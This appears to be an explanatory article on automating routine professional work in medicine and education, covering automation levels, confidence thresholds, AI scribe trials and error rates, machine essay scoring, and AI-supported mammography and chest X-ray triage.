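# Automating routine professional work in medicine and education: high-stakes decisions, accountability and oversight

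## What it means to hand a professional task to a machine

Automating routine professional work means using software to do some or all of a task that doctors, nurses, teachers or examiners repeat many times under similar rules, such as writing up a consultation, reading a scan, marking an essay or renewing a prescription. Some of this software follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large numbers of past cases, and a growing share uses language models, which generate text. Automation is riskier in medicine and education than in work such as invoicing, where a firm can correct an error, because some mistakes cannot be undone. A wrong dose can kill a patient, and a student who loses a university place over a wrong mark may never get it back.

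### The steps inside a prescription renewal

Suppose a 68-year-old woman is about to run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, and her pharmacy sends the clinic a renewal request. Someone at the clinic first gathers her dose, the date of her last visit, her other medicines and her latest blood tests. Someone then has to interpret this information. Her potassium has risen gradually since the spring, and a heart specialist has meanwhile put her on spironolactone. Both drugs tend to raise potassium, and a high enough level can stop the heart. The clinician then chooses whether to renew as before, renew for two weeks and order a blood test, change the drug, or call her. The next step is to act on that choice by sending the order to the pharmacy. Afterwards, somebody should check whether she had the blood test and what it showed.

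For most patients the answer is a quick yes, which is why clinics want to automate the task. But "automate the task" could mean several things, which are usually separated using the framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper divides a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. It argues that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the decision stage, it draws on a ten-point scale that Sheridan had devised with William Verplank. The person does everything at the lowest level. As the level rises, the computer lists the options, then narrows them, then recommends one. Around the middle, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead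 unless the person vetoes the recommendation within a set time. Near the top, it acts first and informs the person later or not at all.

One clinic's software might fetch the record and flag the potassium level on its own, while the doctor still makes the decision and sends the order. Another clinic's might do nothing until the doctor has decided, then fill in the order and send it. Both clinics could truthfully say they had automated prescription renewals, but the risks would be very different. A missing blood test could mislead the doctor at the first clinic, while at the second the doctor has read the chart and the most likely error is clerical.

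Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model to help decide what to automate and how far, and they urged caution because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a doctor who no longer opens the chart to look up a patient's potassium also no longer happens to notice that the patient has lost ten kilos. The model has no separate stage for checking afterwards. This is a gap for medicine and teaching, where that check is often the only step at which anyone learns that the earlier ones went wrong.

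The model also has critics in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what observers see in practice. A diagram of the stages is therefore a poor basis for predicting how carefully a tired doctor will read the two-hundredth prescription renewal of the day, but the stages are still valid as a description of who does what.

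### Assistive and autonomous systems

The most important division in an automated task is between choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistive system's output takes effect only after a professional accepts it, while an autonomous system's output takes effect without a person approving that case first. Software that drafts a lisinopril order for a clinician to sign is assistive. If it sends the order straight to the pharmacy, as Utah has tried in a pilot scheme, it is autonomous. The classification does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

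Official vocabulary follows a different line. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes under which US doctors bill for their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, whose revision its editorial panel accepted in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. "Assistive" software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or a conclusion. "Augmentative" software derives something new, such as a risk score, but stops short of an independent interpretation. "Autonomous" software interprets the data by itself, and it comes in three levels:

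- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a physician must implement or reject it.
- At Level II the physician gets a reasonable opportunity, for instance through an alert, to stop the action before it happens.
- At Level III the software starts treatment automatically, and the treatment continues unless a physician intervenes.

A Level I product is therefore "autonomous" on a billing form but assistive in the sense used here, because nothing happens to the patient until a physician agrees. Levels II and III are autonomous in both senses, because the action goes ahead even if no physician responds. The two senses differ because the AMA uses "automated" to describe how the algorithm gets from input to output. That doesn't cover who authorizes acting on the output, so a buyer has to ask about it separately.

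A signature also guarantees little, because the person signing may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If users approve everything an assistive system produces, it works in practice like an autonomous system, only slower.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one where an error can cause death, lasting injury or a lasting loss of prospects, often with no chance to undo it. Whether the error can be reversed, and how much time there is to correct it before the harm sets in, matter as much as the severity of the harm. An insulin pump that delivers too much leaves minutes or hours to correct the error. A wrong lisinopril renewal leaves days or weeks, and the stakes then depend on when the clinic next tests the patient's blood. A test at two weeks would probably catch the rising potassium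 in time to correct the mistake, but a clinic that waits until next year's check-up would probably miss it, and the mistake could be fatal.

An exam authority can correct a mark at almost any time, but the decisions that depend on it follow the school calendar. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* describes one school where the district sent 59 students' state tests back for rescoring. Twenty-two came back higher, and seven students moved from failing their English exam to passing it. Some of them avoided a year of remedial English, one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another got a simpler path to graduation. The district submitted these tests, and they were not a random sample, so 22 in 59 is not an error rate for Texas's scoring. Nor does a changed mark prove that a machine made the first mistake. The case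 does show that a few points on one of many thousands of near-identical essays can affect a student's classes and path to graduation.

A task is routine if a professional does it often and the cases are much alike, but a mistake in it can still be serious. People easily overlook this because the routine tasks that come to mind tend to be office chores. The Health Foundation, a British charity, argued in a report from the Covid-19 period that the NHS stood to gain from automating everyday work such as handling letters and scheduling appointments, which is a sensible place to start. But one of those letters may be an urgent cancer referral, and software that files it as "non-urgent" has made a high-stakes error while doing a clerical task.

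### Rare errors at large volume

If software makes one million renewal decisions a year and gets one in 10,000 seriously wrong, it makes 100 serious errors a year, even though that record is impressive by most standards.

If the million decisions are spread over 500 clinicians, each is responsible for 2,000 and should expect 0.2 serious errors a year, or one every five years. If the errors fall at random, about 409 of the 500 will see none in a given year, about 82 will see one, and about nine will see two or more. In almost everyone's experience, the system works. If a faulty update doubles the error rate, each clinician should expect 0.4 errors a year instead of 0.2, a change that nobody could detect from their own cases alone. Someone who counted errors across the whole service would see the yearly total heading from 100 towards 200, and would have grounds for suspicion within a month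 or two.

Clinicians who erred at the same rate would also produce 100 serious errors, so the total alone is not an argument against the machine. But the errors would probably be distributed differently. Five hundred clinicians make mistakes for different reasons and with different patients, while one program tends to repeat the same mistake in the same circumstances. All 100 errors might therefore fall on people who take one particular pair of drugs, which is worse for those people. A single repair could then prevent all the errors, provided that someone has collected the cases in one place and recognised them as errors.

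Small trials are poor at ruling out rare serious errors. If a trial of *n* cases finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at 95% confidence. A trial of 1,000 renewals with no serious errors is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 serious errors a year across a million renewals. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious errors.

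### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Few services hand every case to the machine. More often, the software gives each case a score, and a cut-off called the confidence threshold determines whether the machine handles the case or passes it to a professional, which is known as escalation. New Jersey's state tests work roughly this way. A spokesman for the state's education department told Government Technology that an automated engine scores students' written answers, but "unusual" or "borderline" ones go to a person.

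Sensitivity is the share of true cases that such a system detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 renewal requests are unsafe. The software scores each request from 0 to 100, with higher scores for riskier requests. It sends requests that score at or above a threshold to a clinician and renews the rest. The figures below, also invented, show the same software at three thresholds.

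| Threshold | Unsafe, escalated (of 50) | Unsafe, renewed by mistake | Safe, escalated needlessly (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 1 | 285 | 98% | 70% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90% | 90% |
| 80 | 35 | 15 | 19 | 70% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe requests but also gives clinicians more needless reviews, and the number of needless reviews per extra catch rises as the threshold falls. Moving from 80 to 50 catches ten more unsafe requests and adds 76 needless reviews, about eight for each catch. Moving from 50 to 20 catches four more and adds 190 needless reviews, about 48 for each. Whether the second step is worth taking depends on whether one unsafe renewal is worse than 48 needless reviews. That is a judgement about patients and staff time that the software cannot settle, and whoever sets the threshold makes it, knowingly or not.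 Reducing both missed requests and needless reviews would require better software or better information about the patient.

Overall accuracy, the figure featured most in sales material, hides all of this. The software treats 966 of the 1,000 requests correctly at a threshold of 80, but only 714 at a threshold of 20. The threshold of 80 therefore looks the best of the three settings, even though it lets through the largest number of dangerous renewals. A program that renewed every request without checking it would score 95%. The clinician who receives the escalated requests cares instead about the share of them that are unsafe (the positive predictive value), which is 45 in 140 at the middle setting.

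Across a million requests, the middle threshold would let through 5,000 unsafe renewals. Most would do no lasting damage. If one in 50 did, there would be 100 serious errors, as in the earlier example. The lowest threshold would cut these to 20, but it would send clinicians 334,000 requests a year instead of 140,000. At three minutes each, the extra reviews would take 9,700 hours, or between five and six full-time posts. That is a small amount of work to prevent 80 serious injuries or deaths, if the clinicians catch the unsafe renewals the software passes to them.

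### Six forms of automation

Automation in hospitals and schools takes six main forms: drafting notes and lessons, sorting scans by how urgent or suspicious they look, scoring students' work, acting on a patient without prior approval, flagging people at risk, and ranking people for scarce or costly things such as organs and insurance cover. AI use is now common in both sectors. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported using AI in at least one way in their practice, and Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found that 62% of US schoolteachers had used it for their work.

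Physicians and teachers both use AI more for drafting than for diagnosis or grading. The AMA found that 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Ipsos found that 69% of teachers who had used AI had made classroom materials with it, while 15% of them (about 9% of all teachers) had used it for grading or written feedback.

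Surveys of individuals miss automation that institutions introduce from above. Few teachers mark by machine, but Ohio switched to machine scoring for all its state tests in spring 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). ASTP (2025), the federal office for health-technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses.

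Counts of institutions overstate how much doctors use AI. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest records system, had adopted software that listens to consultations and drafts the note. They counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed such a tool or was installing one, so the figure does not show how many doctors use it. Regulators' lists are an even less direct measure of use. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices had reached 1,615 entries by September 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *AI Adoption in US Hospitals Statistics* (2026), but a device is listed once it may be marketed, whether or not any hospital uses it.

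## Drafting clinical notes and teaching materials

Most US hospitals on Epic have adopted ambient scribes, which record consultations and draft clinical notes. These are assistive systems because a clinician has to sign each note. Hospitals buy them because notes take so long to write. US physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*). Teachers similarly use language models to draft worksheets and lesson plans, which they then check and adapt.

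### From conversation to signed note

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril sees her family doctor about a sore knee and mentions that a heart specialist has started her on spironolactone. With her permission, the doctor is recording the visit on a phone app. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that labels who said what, and a language model condenses it into a draft note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the draft arrives within minutes at Stanford's emergency department, split into history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and it joins the patient's record. According to *Beyond human ears*, an overview of the risks, some stand-alone products require the doctor to copy the text across by hand.

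A recording captures only what people say aloud. If the doctor bends a patient's knee, finds it swollen and says nothing, the software has no finding to write down. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), a simulation study of two commercial scribes, reports a draft whose examination section did not state which ear the doctor had looked at.

The transcript can contain wrong words or attribute speech to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, in which physicians found drafts that changed an electrocardiogram to an echocardiogram and listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A language model can make the same mistakes from a correct transcript, and the finished draft doesn't show whether the transcription or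 the model caused the error.

The language model also has to leave out most of the conversation, and it may omit something important, such as a remark about spironolactone in a visit about a knee. It can add errors too. The Davis drafts included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

Doctors are supposed to catch these errors when they edit the drafts. In the Davis pilot, the vendor's data on 960 notes showed that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the drafts unchanged. These figures are weak evidence of how closely physicians read the drafts, because a physician may read a good draft carefully and find nothing to change. Biro suggests that omissions are harder to spot than inventions, because the doctor has to remember what is missing, perhaps after seeing several more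 patients.

Accurately worded notes can still be entered into the record incorrectly. While the University of Wisconsin's health system was introducing its scribe, a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis documentation from 79% to 35%, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). Staff found the fault because they were auditing the notes, and accuracy recovered after they redesigned the template and retrained users.

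### Time and burnout in the trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial, begun in November 2024, that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties at UCLA to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, which leaves a difference of about 23 seconds. The researchers estimated that Nabla reduced time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group. The estimate for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. These averages cover all visits, but physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, so the saving on a visit with a scribe was probably larger.

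Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either product compared with the control group. Burnout was a secondary outcome, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the result.

The 24-week Wisconsin trial made well-being its main outcome. It used a stepped-wedge design: all 66 clinicians started using the tool in three random waves, six weeks apart, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Their burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Afshar and Baumann (2026) reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose too little to count as an improvement.

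Time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. The health system's own press release, UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, gives 30 minutes, which matches a different result, the fall in work outside working hours. That result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, while the fall in time spent on notes remained significant in a similar check.

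These clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who volunteer for a tool may feel better partly because they got it. They may also misjudge how much time it saves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found that most clinicians in a single medical group thought they were saving hours a week outside clinic, while computer logs showed that the heavier users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. Burnout in the group did not change significantly. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke try two products in turn. Burnout fell with both and after-hours work hardly changed, but the trial had no comparison group without a scribe.

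The largest of these studies, by Rotenstein and colleagues, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. Relative to the change among non-users, users' documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes (about 10%) and their total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes (about 3%). Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. The study was not randomised, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

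The study found a saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours with patients, but reports of it use different units. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* gives the saving per encounter, while Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* calls it daily. "Daily" is right for a clinician with a full day of clinic but overstates the saving for one with a half-day. "Per encounter" is impossible, because users spent about 161 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours before adoption, and saving 16 minutes a visit would have eliminated nearly all of that after ten patients.

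Savings also varied widely around the average. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, but only about a third of adopters used it that much. Primary care clinicians saved about as much as these heavy users, while surgical specialists saved seven minutes.

### How many drafts contain errors

In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians rated 356 of their own drafts. Of these, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% included something made up, and 9.3% misreported something from the visit, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

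At that rate, the 7,545 notes in the two-month pilot would have included about 400 such drafts. If physicians had left these unedited as often as the rest, about 60 would have entered the record unchanged. The true number may be lower, since physicians are more likely to edit a bad draft. But some errors will have survived in notes where physicians edited other passages.

Biro found far more errors, with 127 in 31 of 44 drafts. Much of the gap is probably due to how the errors were counted. Biro's reviewers were medical residents who had read the doctor's part from a script and were looking for errors. The Davis physicians filled in a short survey, typically about four hours after the visit, and could not report that a draft had left out a detail if they had forgotten it themselves.

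Both studies tested products from 2024 or earlier, but newer work also finds problems. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration and published in April 2026, 11 AI scribes and three human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. The human notes scored higher in every domain, The Hospitalist reports, and in a case of acute back pain they averaged 43.8 points out of 50, against 20.3 for the AI scribes. The test was hard, with accented speech in two visits, background noise in one and masks in one. In a clinic, a doctor would also have edited the software's notes before signing them.

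The Wisconsin team got a much more favorable result. Its sample of 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but a language model graded them. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes already in use, lists 618 findings of 17 kinds, separately estimates how many distinct errors they represent, and reviews its candidate errors under four standards. A single error rate for "AI scribes" means little without the reviewer's standard.

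### When someone relies on the note

If the note omits a drug, the doctor who heard the conversation can still correct this clerical error on the day of the visit. It becomes a clinical error when someone else acts on the note. Three months later, the woman's pharmacy asks to renew her lisinopril. The note doesn't mention spironolactone, so nothing in it prompts a colleague or a renewal program to check her potassium. The doctor's signature adds to the problem by giving the software's wording the same standing as the doctor's own observations.

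An invented diagnosis can spread beyond the original note. If a note wrongly records diabetes, the next doctor may copy it into a referral, and a program that predicts inpatients' risks may count it as a risk factor. A careful doctor might wonder why the patient takes no diabetes medicine, but a program will catch the contradiction only if someone has built in that check.

There is little evidence on how often this kind of harm happens. Physicians in the UCLA trial used a scribe in about 15,000 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. Even if none of those visits led to serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in 5,000 visits. A two-month trial would also miss most of these harms, because they surface only when somebody uses the note.

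### Consent to recording

Some US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. The UCLA trial required physicians to tell patients about the recording and get their verbal consent, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*.

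Refusal rates varied widely. UCLA Health reports "fewer than 10%", while Afshar and Baumann report that 22 patients in Wisconsin declined, or 0.08%. Differences between the patients could explain some of the gap, but how staff ask, and whether they record refusals, probably matters more. A patient who is already undressed and worried may not feel free to say no. Consent also gets harder when a relative is in the room, as the spouse's anxiety medication at Davis illustrates. At Stanford, the note includes a standard statement that the doctor notified the patient. This is weak evidence of consent, because a doctor can notify patients without asking them and can leave the statement in by habit.

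### Effects on billing

US doctors bill most clinic visits at one of several levels, with higher payment for more complex visits. A scribe that records every problem a patient mentions could justify a higher level for the same visit. Doctors who used to leave some of their work out of the notes would then be paid properly for it. But insurers would also pay more for unchanged care, and an examination finding that the scribe invented would also support a higher bill.

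The revenue gains estimated so far are small. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated an extra $167 a month per clinician at Medicare rates, but could not tell whether it came from extra visits or higher billing levels. Users saw 0.49 more patients a week, or about two a month, so the gain equals roughly $79 per extra visit. Medicare pays about that much for a routine follow-up, so the extra visits alone could account for the gain. However, the margins of error are too wide to rule out some rise in billing levels.

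In Wisconsin, professional coders scored how well clinical notes matched the diagnoses finally billed. They gave scribe-drafted notes 6.87 out of 10 and notes that clinicians wrote themselves 5.94. This is reassuring about paperwork, but an auditor would have to compare the note with what happened during the visit to know whether the bill was right.

### Drafting lessons

The best-known trial with teachers comes from the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools. Its *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (2024), which the National Foundation for Educational Research evaluated, covered 259 science teachers of lower-secondary classes in 68 schools. One group planned lessons with ChatGPT and a short guide to using it, and the other planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent about 56 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the other group's average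 of about 82 minutes. Expert judges who did not know which group had produced the materials saw no noticeable difference in quality.

As a proportion, this is about three times the saving on notes in the studies by Lukac et al. and Rotenstein et al. One likely reason is that a lesson on photosynthesis resembles thousands of published ones, while a clinical note has to match a single conversation. A teacher who knows the subject can also check a worksheet by reading it, whereas a clinician checking a note has to recall what the patient said.

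The trial covered only one subject and one age range, used 2024 models, and relied on teachers' own reports of their planning time. Comparing materials also can't establish whether pupils learned as much. An error in a worksheet reaches a whole class at once, but the teacher can usually correct it in the next lesson, well before it affects any pupil's prospects.

### Where the saved time goes

Half an extra visit a week is a small part of a clinician's work, so most of the time saved on notes did not go to seeing more patients. None of the five health systems in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe. The study did not track how clinicians used the saved time, but Rotenstein told MedPage Today that they were probably spending it on messages, chart review and contact with colleagues, according to Becker's ASC's *AI scribes underdeliver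 on cutting down after hours charting*. Users' total time on the electronic record fell by less than their documentation time, which is consistent with this explanation.

More attention during the visit may matter more than the time saved. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the time savings are too small to fully explain the drops in burnout that other studies have found. A doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient and doesn't have to remember the whole conversation until evening. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more present and their explanations as clearer. Only 20 of the 856 people invited took part, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic.

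Hospitals can also save money by replacing human scribes with AI ones. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million, according to Afshar and Baumann. But clinicians who already had a human scribe may spend more time on notes after the switch. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises an emergency department pilot in which doctors treating adults spent 4.3 minutes in the notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 with a human one.

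Schools are less able to use saved time to teach more pupils, because the timetable fixes how many each teacher sees. Teachers are more likely to spend the 25 minutes saved each week on other preparation or marking, or to go home earlier, unless their school responds by giving them more classes.

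## Sorting medical images by the machine's confidence

A doctor has to sign every note that an ambient scribe drafts, but software that sorts scans can determine whether a doctor sees a scan at all. The number of people who look at each image (two, one or none) depends on how its score compares with a confidence threshold. The same program can therefore be assistive for one patient and autonomous for another.

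### Two readers, one or none

The best evidence comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), with difficult cases settled at a joint meeting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the reading as repetitive work, with hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer. Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, says about 97% are normal.

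The most cautious design keeps both radiologists and shows them the software's assessment. PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, tested this approach. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed. ScreenTrustCAD went further and made the software an independent third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Any examination the software scored above a preset threshold went to the joint meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it.

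Neither of these designs reduces the number of radiologists per mammogram. A programme can reduce it by dropping the second reader when the score is low, as the large Swedish trial MASAI did, or by letting the software report the clearest cases by itself.

| Design | Radiologists reading a low-scoring mammogram | Radiologists reading a high-scoring mammogram | Largest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with AI support | 2 | 2 | PRAIM, not randomised |
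| Triage to a single reader | 1 | 2 | MASAI, randomised |
| Normal report with no reader | 0 | At least 1 | PRAIM, which tested double reading |

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The analysis excluded 19 of the women.

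A program called Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of all examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with flagged examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The software marked suspicious spots on the image when the score was 8 or higher, but Hernström and colleagues had the radiologists look at the image without the marks first. The radiologists could see the overall score from the start, so a low score may have made some of them less careful. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then went through standard reading.

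Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. This reduction follows almost directly from the design, because using one reader instead of two for nine in ten examinations removes 45% of the readings. The trial was needed to find out whether more cancers would be missed.

At screening, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group, of whom about 30% had cancer, and 1,027 in the control group, of whom about 26% did.

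Some small cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards.

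In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (about 93). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

### Why fewer interval cancers remain unproven

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the rate of interval cancers with AI-supported reading was at most 20% higher than with double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just under 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority.

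The range also includes 1, which means no difference. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% increase would mean about 0.3 extra cases per 1,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nonetheless introduced the trial as having achieved a 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, described the same 12% as nonsignificant. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to confirm a true reduction of that size.

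The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but the count was 65 higher in the AI group. Part of this difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that double reading missed and that had not come to light within two years. Some of these will turn up later, when they are harder to treat, so finding them early helps, but others would never have caused trouble, and finding them leads to needless treatment.

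The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists also found 68 in situ cancers (those confined to the milk ducts or lobules) in the AI group, against 45 in the comparison group, and about half of that increase was high-grade, the kind more likely to progress. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though Gommers and colleagues reported that comparison only descriptively.

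Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that results from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine may not apply elsewhere. The software version also dates from 2021. Results in Denmark's screening programme changed in the same direction after it introduced AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and reading work fell by a third, but that comparison was not randomised.

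MASAI therefore gives good evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most women. It gives no direct evidence about replacing the remaining radiologist, because a radiologist still read every examination. A cancer that a single reader caught in a low-scoring mammogram counted as detected in the trial, but a system with no reader would have missed it.

### Results that no doctor checks

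Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for this damage in primary care, with no clinician interpreting the result. The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The authorisation doesn't establish how many clinics use IDx-DR today or how accurate it is there.

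Retinal screening suits this design better than most imaging. The software looks for one disease in patients already diagnosed with diabetes, whereas software that reports a chest X-ray as normal has to rule out dozens of conditions. An eye specialist can examine anyone with a positive result, and the next screening may still find early damage that was missed.

Vara announced in September 2026 that its breast-screening software had received European clearance to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist. The clearance covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who see a doctor about a lump. PRAIM, the main study Vara cites, tested radiologists with AI support rather than software reporting mammograms on its own, as The Next Web points out.

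Vara attributes the approval to its monitoring system, which tracks equipment changes, cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If these move outside set limits, the system switches the site back to full reading. This should catch a sudden failure. A slow rise in missed cancers would be harder to detect, because the most direct evidence is interval cancers, which take up to two years to appear. The company does not expect screening programmes to adopt the no-reader mode immediately.

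### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Usually only one radiologist reads a hospital chest X-ray, so software cannot replace a second reader. It can help that radiologist work faster, but it can reduce the number of X-rays to read only if it handles some without human review. Autonomy is therefore more actively debated for chest X-rays than for breast screening.

Oxipit's ChestLink received European clearance in March 2022 to issue reports on its own for X-rays that show no abnormalities. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* presented it as the first approved imaging product to make diagnoses autonomously, although IDx-DR had come four years earlier. According to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, the company claimed that pilots on more than 500,000 films had shown 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. At 99% sensitivity, one abnormal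 film in 100 gets a normal report, so the claim of no clinically relevant errors depends on who judged which missed abnormalities mattered.

Danish researchers then tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChestLink cleared 130 films, of which 120 were normal and ten were not. That is 8.5% of all films, which is the share that determines the work saved. The review lists the share sorted automatically as 28%, but that is the share of normal films that ChestLink cleared.

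The same group then studied 1,961 patients from four hospitals, using a commercial tool adapted for the purpose. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the software's output, judged 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the software could correctly clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays while keeping sensitivity at 98% or more.

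### What a stricter threshold costs

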